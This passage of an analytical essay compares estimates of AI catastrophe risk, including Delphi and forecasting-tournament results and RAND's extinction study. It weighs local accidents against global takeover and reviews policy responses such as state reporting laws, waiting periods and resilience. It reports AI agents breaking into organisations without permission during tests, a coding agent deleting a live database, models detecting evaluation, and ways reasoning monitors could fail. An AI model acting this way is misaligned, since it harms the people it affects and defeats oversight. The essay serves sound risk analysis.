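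Suppose an AI system that manages electricity blacks out three countries for a week, and engineers then disconnect it and restore the supply by hand. This is a catastrophe by the study's definition, but it is a local scenario because people outside the system never lost the ability to act.

The harm may not need to come from a single event, since the question asked about harm over five years. One expert thought that AI discrimination in areas such as hiring, insurance and lending would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year. At that rate, the harm would reach the $100 billion threshold in five years without anything most people would call a disaster. California's threshold, by contrast, applies to a single incident.

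The misalignment category is also broader than takeover. One expert gave the example of a coding agent that deletes a table from a company's live database, which is roughly what Replit's agent did in 2025. The expert said the same mistake in an aviation authority's passenger records would cause mayhem. The last example, and the only one that would end human control, was an AI system that runs laboratory experiments and accidentally creates a virus that kills everyone.

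The study gives no way to tell what share of the 17% involves a takeover. The chance of a takeover by 2030 would be 0.17% if one in 100 of the catastrophes involved one, and 8.5% if half did.

Nor can we add the 24 risks together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

**1 − 0.9^18 = 85%**

If all 18 categories described the same catastrophe, the overall probability would be 10%. The actual probability depends on how much the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about overlap, but they say the catastrophes are probably correlated.

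The experts may also have been unusually worried, because some volunteered for the study and each rated only their own subjects. Someone who dismisses the risk of misalignment is unlikely to have spent two years studying it. When Saeri and colleagues asked the whole panel to name up to three top concerns from the full list, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

### What the forecasters predicted

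The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events months or years ahead, and specialists in particular dangers. In the tournament, an event counted as an AI catastrophe only if it killed more than 10% of humanity.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
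| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The 3% was the specialists' median, although Saeri and colleagues attribute it to the tournament's forecasters. The superforecasters' figure was about one-eighth as high.

The tournament and the Delphi study could both be right, because the tournament's definition of catastrophe requires 800 million deaths and the Delphi study's doesn't require any. If there is a 17% chance of a misalignment catastrophe by 2030 in the broad Delphi sense, the tournament's specialists could be right only if no more than about one in 50 of these catastrophes went on to kill 800 million people. For the superforecasters to be right, the share could be no more than one in 1,700.

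People could agree on how likely AI is to cause $100 billion of damage and still disagree about how often that would lead to something much worse. Carlsmith thought that two in five AI failures that cause a trillion dollars of damage would end with humanity permanently disempowered, though he was considering a different outcome over a much longer period.

One weakness of the tournament's low figures is that its participants expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030, but it happened in 2025. People who expect powerful AI to arrive late will tend to see less danger from it before 2030. However, the organisers later found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their concern about extinction,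 so we can't simply trust the risk estimates of whoever predicted progress best.

A later project by Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find out why people disagree so much. It had 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, discuss their reasons over several weeks. Neither group moved much towards the other. The concerned group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics ended with a median of 0.12%.

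The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many of the sceptics evidently accepted that AI could eventually do terrible harm but doubted that a catastrophe would come quickly. This suggests that gradual routes to catastrophe, like those Kulveit and colleagues describe, may be less controversial than a sudden takeover, though the estimates may also be high because the period is so long.

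Saeri and colleagues defend their higher figures by noting that estimates on forecasting platforms are within an order of magnitude of them. They cite a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of losses. This defence is fairly weak, because an estimate of 17% is within an order of magnitude of anything from 1.7% to 100%. The Metaculus question also sets a different threshold, with far fewer deaths than the Delphi study but twice the financial loss.

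### How researchers divided the danger in 2021

Most surveys ask for the total risk from AI. In 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance how that total was divided among scenarios. Of the 135 people they contacted, 75 replied.

The researchers had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely each of several explanations was:

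- A single superintelligent system took over.
- Many systems that sought influence gradually gained power over people.
- AI systems pursued easily measured goals, such as profit, until people lost the ability to correct the course.
- AI caused or worsened a war.
- People misused AI in some other way.
- Something else happened.

On average, the respondents spread their probabilities fairly evenly across the explanations, but individual answers differed greatly and most people were unsure of their own. The classic takeover by one system was therefore only part of what worried these specialists, even though it received most of the attention in early writing.

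The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since the respondents had not seen AI agents that could break into companies. It also doesn't show how likely any of these outcomes is overall. Somebody who thinks a superintelligent takeover accounts for 20% of the total risk will put its probability at 10% if they think the total risk is 50%, but at 0.2% if they think it is 1%.

### RAND's two assessments

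A US law passed in 2022 required the government to assess global catastrophic risks, and RAND did much of the work. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, compared AI with five other hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, and rapid climate change. They reviewed existing research to assess how likely each hazard was, what its consequences would be, how it might change over the next decade, and how uncertain the evidence was. They concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been rising and would probably continue to do so.

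AI was hard to rate separately because part of its danger comes through the other hazards. For instance, it could help somebody make a pathogen or leave leaders less time to decide during a nuclear crisis. Willis and colleagues therefore treated it partly as an amplifier of other risks. If the yearly chance of a severe pandemic is 1% and AI raises it to 1.2%, one assessor might count the extra 0.2 percentage points as AI risk and another as pandemic risk. The first would give AI a higher rating even though the two agree on the facts.

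In RAND's second, much narrower study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two colleagues looked for a plausible way AI could kill every human being. They examined nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or geoengineering. It found that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about by any of these routes, but could not rule it out. Nuclear war was judged unlikely to kill everyone, because some people would survive even a severe nuclear winter. Pathogens and geoengineering were harder to dismiss. In each case, an AI system would have to pursue extinction deliberately, gain control of important physical systems, keep operating without human maintenance,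 and persuade or deceive people to avoid being stopped. Most of this would take time, which would give people a chance to notice and respond.

Vermeer described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and said he personally finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than "AI doom".

These findings make it hard to see how a local accident could cause extinction. A dosing program or a trading algorithm has no goal of causing extinction, and it would stop working soon after the people who maintain it disappeared. The findings are much less reassuring about the global scenario. A system could take permanent control and leave most people alive, and an attack that killed 90% of humanity would not count as extinction.

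If capable researchers cannot find a way for AI to kill everyone, that is reasonable evidence that no easy way exists, but weaker evidence that a system much better at research than they are could not find one. Vermeer and colleagues did not estimate the probability of extinction.

### The International AI Safety Report's judgement

In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control in the report's strict sense, but were improving in relevant areas, such as working for longer without supervision. They gave no probability of their own and reported that experts disagree widely. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

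The summer's incidents do not contradict this judgement, because they were too easy to end. They do make it seem less secure, because working around containment is one of the abilities a system would need for a more lasting escape.

When experts disagree about the risk, the true figure may not lie in the middle of their estimates. The two groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' report gave 0.12% and 20%, which average to about 10%, a figure that probably nobody in either group would have defended.

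### Why the numbers cannot be ranked

These assessments used different outcomes, deadlines and assumptions.

| Assessment | Who judged | Outcome | Deadline | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Specialists in each risk | $100 billion lost, more than a million deaths, or comparable harm | 2030 | With or without new mitigations |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters and specialists | More than 10% of humanity dead, or extinction | 2030 and 2100 | None |
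| Rosenberg and colleagues | Concerned people and sceptics | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | None |
| Clarke and colleagues | AI safety and governance researchers | Types of existential catastrophe | None | The catastrophe has happened |
| RAND, 2025 | Three RAND researchers | Extinction | None | AI tries to cause it |

Converting the numbers to a common period is of limited use because it requires assuming how the risk changes over time. If a risk has a 17% chance of happening in five years and stays constant, its chance of happening at least once in 75 years is 94%. But the risk probably won't stay constant, because AI is becoming more capable, people may become better at controlling it, and a catastrophe would change policy. We therefore can't infer much about 2100 from a five-year figure, or work out from a figure for 2100 how much of the danger comes before 2030.

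Assumptions about policy cause a similar problem. Saeri and colleagues' business-as-usual figure assumes that nobody adds new safeguards. A forecaster predicting what will happen must also guess which safeguards people will add, and will normally give a lower number even with the same beliefs about AI. Christiano's estimate of "something like a coin flip" assumes that development continues as fast as possible.

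Wording can also change the answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and gave different people different versions of a question about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when they asked about future AI advances causing this outcome, and 10% when they asked about human inability to control AI causing it. The second possibility is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. That 5-point difference is as large as many people's whole estimate, so a gap of a few points between separate studies may not be meaningful.

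The choice of respondents affects the ratings even more. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years and resemble past events. Specialists understand the technology better, but they chose their field partly because the technology worried them. Research on calibration can't settle which group to trust, because neither has a track record of forecasting a loss of human control.

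We can still compare figures that share the same respondents, threshold and deadline. The Delphi experts rated catastrophe from dangerous capabilities as more likely than catastrophe from false information, and the tournament's specialists thought a mass-casualty catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction.

### Base rates for one scenario but not the other

Insurers estimate the risk of a house fire by counting fires. We can estimate the risk of many local accidents in the same way. If 1,000 automated water plants had 12 serious dosing failures in four years, the rate would be three a year, or 0.3% per plant. A regulator could then check whether adding a second chlorine gauge reduced the rate.

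Some natural catastrophes also have usable records, because asteroids and supervolcanoes left traces long before anyone could observe them. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes.

Suppose ten years pass without an AI takeover, counting from the first year in which AI systems could plausibly attempt one. If the yearly chance of a takeover were 26%, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through all ten years without one. This record would therefore rule out only very high yearly risks, and would be compatible with 10%, 1% or zero. It would also be a poor guide to later years if the systems kept changing.

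Even local base rates depend on what researchers count. In AISI's hacking exercise, agents acted against real people or organisations without permission in ten of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about 0.004%. AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's. AISI had connected its agents to the internet and counted attempts as well as successes, while Anthropic searched a much larger collection of runs for actual break-ins. Neither figure measures how often an AI assistant in an ordinary office will attack somebody.

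More data can reduce this uncertainty. If companies recorded how many tasks their agents perform, how often the agents exceed their permissions, and how much harm follows, researchers could estimate the rate of local failures for the next year and later check the estimate. Nobody can check a 3% estimate of takeover in 2100 this way, because a single outcome would not show whether 3% was the right probability.

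## Whether local accidents can help prevent a global catastrophe

Researchers can count local failures, such as an agent deleting a database or breaking into a company, and engineers can learn from them. These lessons could help people prevent an AI takeover if local and global failures have enough in common. Otherwise, the world could become very good at handling local accidents and still lose control of advanced AI.

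### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* that societies usually become safer through resilience, by which he meant learning from errors and recovering in better shape. Nobody can foresee every way a new machine will fail. Using it on a modest scale reveals some of its faults while the damage is still small, so people can correct the design. Wildavsky thought that avoiding change was risky too. If a city rejects automatic chlorine dosing because the software might fail, its tired night staff will go on making the mistakes they already make.

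The US think tank AEI applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that a system cannot adapt to new dangers if its parts never face any risks, and concludes that open-source AI should be a cornerstone of safety policy. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because trial and error works when people can undo their errors, and a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of strangers have downloaded it.

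In 2002, Bostrom argued against relying on trial and error for existential risks, because after such a disaster there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before it had ever happened. He also warned that our institutions and attitudes to risk developed through disasters that humanity survived, such as epidemics, earthquakes and Chernobyl.

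Wildavsky and Bostrom disagree less than this suggests. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Bostrom noted that we can sometimes learn about large disasters from small ones. For example, small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of an impact big enough to wipe out species.

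A local AI accident may be a worse guide to a global catastrophe than a small meteor is to a large one. Small and large meteors obey the same physics, and observing them does not change their course. A highly capable AI system, however, might behave differently from a weaker one because it is better at working out who is watching.

### From an accident to a lasting fix

For local accidents to help prevent a takeover, four things have to be true:

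- Local and global failures share causes.
- People notice the accidents and report them.
- Institutions respond in time.
- The fixes still work on more capable systems.

Local and global failures share some causes. Stix and colleagues think either misalignment or a "pure malfunction" could set off a catastrophic loss of control, and both also cause small accidents. We can therefore learn a lot from accidents about how organisations give a system too much access, ignore alarms and hesitate to switch it off. We can learn less from them about the covert preparation Bostrom describes, because it produces no accidents to study.

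Reporting is less reliable. Some of the 2026 break-ins went unnoticed for months. Governments may also suppress bad news. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report from the US security think tank CNAS, judged that AI catastrophes were especially likely to originate in China, partly because the government there censors information about accidents.

The response to the 2026 incidents was quick but weak. On 29 September, 11 weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It also calls on companies to make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects that wording to the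 incidents three signatories had disclosed. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

Laws take longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends asking of any AI policy whether the evidence will arrive before the risks are locked in. Acting in time becomes harder as AI speeds up its own development. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At that rate, the models would make almost four years' worth of unaided progress in the two years it might take to pass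 and enforce a law.

The hardest question is whether today's fixes will work on more capable systems. Newer Claude models attacked less often when researchers replayed the 2026 incidents, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may fail if a later model leaves out its real reasons. Cutting a model's network connection is more dependable because nobody has to know what the model is thinking.

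A rough calculation shows why this last condition matters so much. Suppose half of all local accidents share a cause with a possible takeover, people report half of those, and institutions fix the cause in time in 40% of the reported cases. Each accident then has a 10% chance of producing a relevant fix. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that such fixes work on far more capable systems, and that if one works, they all do. After n accidents, the chance of having at least one fix that works is

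**0.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)**

This comes to 44% after 20 accidents and just under 50% after 50. More accidents, or better reporting of them, could not raise it above 50%. The numbers are invented, and one working fix might not prevent a takeover, but more experience with weak systems can't make up for fixes that fail on strong ones.

### Which safeguards serve both scenarios

| Safeguard | Against local harm | Against a global takeover |
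|---|---|---|
| Limited access and permissions | Cap the damage a fault can do | Make it harder to accumulate resources, unless the system persuades people to grant more |
| Working shutdown | Ends the harm | Useful only until the system controls the equipment or has hidden copies |
| Incident reporting | Warns others who run similar systems | Helps only if smaller failures come first |
| Liability | Gives companies a reason to take care | Too weak, since nobody could collect afterwards |
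| Assessment before training or release | Catches some faults early | May be the last chance to stop a dangerous system |
| Limits on the pace of development | Do little about systems already in use | Give people time to find faults and build defences |

Limited access and early assessment do most for both scenarios. Shutdown also helps with both, but people have to use it early.

Liability suits local harm because a company can usually pay for it. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is considering a product with a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $5 billion. It might go ahead for a profit of $10 billion. Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law, but he doesn't think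 liability alone can ensure safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is often critical of Amodei, agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

### Apollo Research's framework

Stix and colleagues build their policy advice around limited access. Researchers still know little about which abilities and tendencies would lead a system to escape control, so the framework concentrates on what people can decide from outside:

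- **Deployment context:** what the system is for and where it operates.
- **Affordances:** the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world.
- **Permissions:** what it may do with them.

The freezer agent from the earlier example works in a high-stakes context because the warehouses hold food and medicine for many towns, so the company should check whether a failure could spread to hospitals or shops. For each affordance, the company should ask whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible. Cutting an electricity bill doesn't require the ability to create user accounts, so the agent shouldn't have it. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent should have only the permissions its task needs. It might be free to raise a freezer's temperature by one degree but need a manager's approval to switch it off. These two restrictions would have prevented most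 of the $2 billion loss, whether the agent was misaligned or faulty.

A government could use the same framework to guard against a takeover. It could bar the battery company's system from running power grids and ports, since the system doesn't need to run them to make batteries. But each contract to run a grid or port might look sensible to the people who signed it, so some authority would have to keep track of everything the system controlled.

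Stix and colleagues count AI research as a high-stakes context, along with the military and critical infrastructure. That choice looks more justified after the 2026 incidents, which began in the testing programmes of AI developers and a government institute.

They doubt that such restrictions will last. Companies and governments have strong incentives to give more capable systems more access, and an advanced system might manipulate its users into granting it. Society will therefore probably enter what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Solving the alignment problem would not end this state, because well-aligned systems can still malfunction.

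From then on, people would have to prevent disaster indefinitely. Stix and colleagues recommend identifying threats in advance, setting rules on acceptable uses, testing systems before deployment, monitoring them constantly, and preparing emergency plans that are easy to carry out. They don't estimate the odds of success. If the chance of a disaster were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years would be about 61%.

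This argument is theoretical, and people may be better able to revoke access than it implies. Uber took its self-driving cars off public roads within a day of the crash in Tempe. Withdrawing a system that runs hospitals or payrolls would be much harder, so the framework will work best if governments apply it before anyone depends on the system.

### Reporting and audit laws

Three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report incidents or submit to audits. The details below come from summaries by The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

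| Law | Main duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and audits begin in 2028 |

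The reporting rules suit local harm, since a report filed within 72 hours can give other companies time to check their own systems. But New York's penalties are small for the companies its law covers. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or less than 0.2% of that revenue. A company that feared for its reputation might prefer paying the fine to reporting an incident.

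Audits could help with both scenarios because an auditor can find weak controls before anything goes wrong. However, a developer can train several models between annual audits. In November 2026, Christiano saw a meaningful risk of takeover within six to twelve months. The first Illinois audits will come more than a year after that warning, which may be too late if he is right.

Experts were pessimistic about measures like these even before most of them became law. In January and February 2025, Romanosky and colleagues asked a panel of 24 experts to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The experts were unsure whether most of the categories were desirable or feasible, and their doubts about feasibility grew during the study. They thought the most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They considered mandatory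 audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising.

The measures the panel favoured are mostly tools for learning from mistakes. Romanosky and colleagues suggest well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours that would protect researchers from lawsuits when they look for faults in a company's systems. Both would help people discover local failures. The panel rated mandatory standards among the least promising measures, but these standards are closer to what Bostrom's argument supports, since they can require precautions before anyone has been harmed.

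The experts' ratings also reflected feasibility, so a measure with a low rating could still work if enforced. The experts considered comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, and Romanosky and colleagues concluded that progress might depend on the states and on voluntary measures. The state laws and the White House accord have largely followed that pattern. But Illinois has adopted mandatory audits, so at least one of the ideas the panel considered least promising was more feasible than the ratings suggest.

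### A waiting period for new models

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines possible legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles:

- Developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before they release it.
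- The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both training and release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models above certain capability thresholds could go ahead only with matching gains in safety and security.

Almost all of this applies before a model reaches the public, so it addresses the global scenario more than the local one. The waiting period is initially 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend it. It is meant to stop models from building ever better successors without human involvement or understanding.

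Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, although safety and security teams may use it. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and says it used some of the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to competition and investor pressure.

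In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. If Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that by only 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days each time would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Häggström wants the company to stop altogether, even if its competitors don't. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that people can build AI safely, that stopping would mean losing great benefits, and that authoritarian states might build it first.

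Häggström's calculation leaves out what people could learn during the wait. If researchers found a dangerous tendency by then, the developer could keep the model away from its successor's training for much longer. The 2026 incidents suggest that 14 days is too short to find one. OpenAI began stopping its tests about seven weeks after staff first saw an agent using a message board, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its break-ins. A 60-day wait might have been long enough in OpenAI's case, but even 90 days would have been too short in Anthropic's. Better monitoring could shorten the time people need, so developers should combine it with the wait.

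In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to any self-regulation by the industry. He accepts that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason to put a regulator in charge of the waiting period, as Amodei's proposal would, but it doesn't show that the waiting period is a bad idea.

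### Resilience and its limits

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that people who want to slow AI down often share a mistaken assumption with the industry's enthusiasts, that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They take seriously the possibility that AI could automate its own research, and they are testing it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by AI agents.

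They favour many kinds of defence besides alignment, and call resilience "the most neglected component today". One reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. A careful company can align its own model, but that won't protect a hospital from somebody else's model. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends resilience, and suggests stronger cyber defences, public health plans and ways of communicating in a crisis.

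Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform institutions, and they criticise people who treat existing ones as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI might find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how testing could become faster. Accident investigation is also slow. The NTSB took until 2019 to publish its findings on the March 2018 Uber crash, and by 2026 a developer could train several new models in that time. For learning from accidents to work for AI, investigators will have to publish useful findings within weeks.

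This approach builds on an earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that AI may be so different from those technologies that better governance and progress on alignment are urgent.

Resilience depends on someone still being able to recover. CNAS defines an existential risk as one that threatens to overwhelm every state's ability to respond, whereas a catastrophe demands the highest level of response but leaves states able to respond. If an AI system controlled the power grids, factories and weapons, hospital backup plans would not help people regain control.

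Before that point, resilience can make a takeover less likely. As Sotala argued, the skill an AI system needs to take over depends on the defences it faces, and Bales expects a society already in crisis to struggle to organise to resist a takeover. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is harder to blackmail, and a country that can run its power grid by hand can disconnect a system it no longer trusts without losing electricity.

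The Federation of American Scientists adds that resilience should not become an excuse for failing to address preventable risks. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, so their position is compatible with a waiting period. They differ from Häggström mainly over how quickly a dangerous system could get past the limits that people and organisations place on it. Local accidents could provide many useful warnings if that took years, but if it took weeks, people would have to rely on precautions they had already taken.
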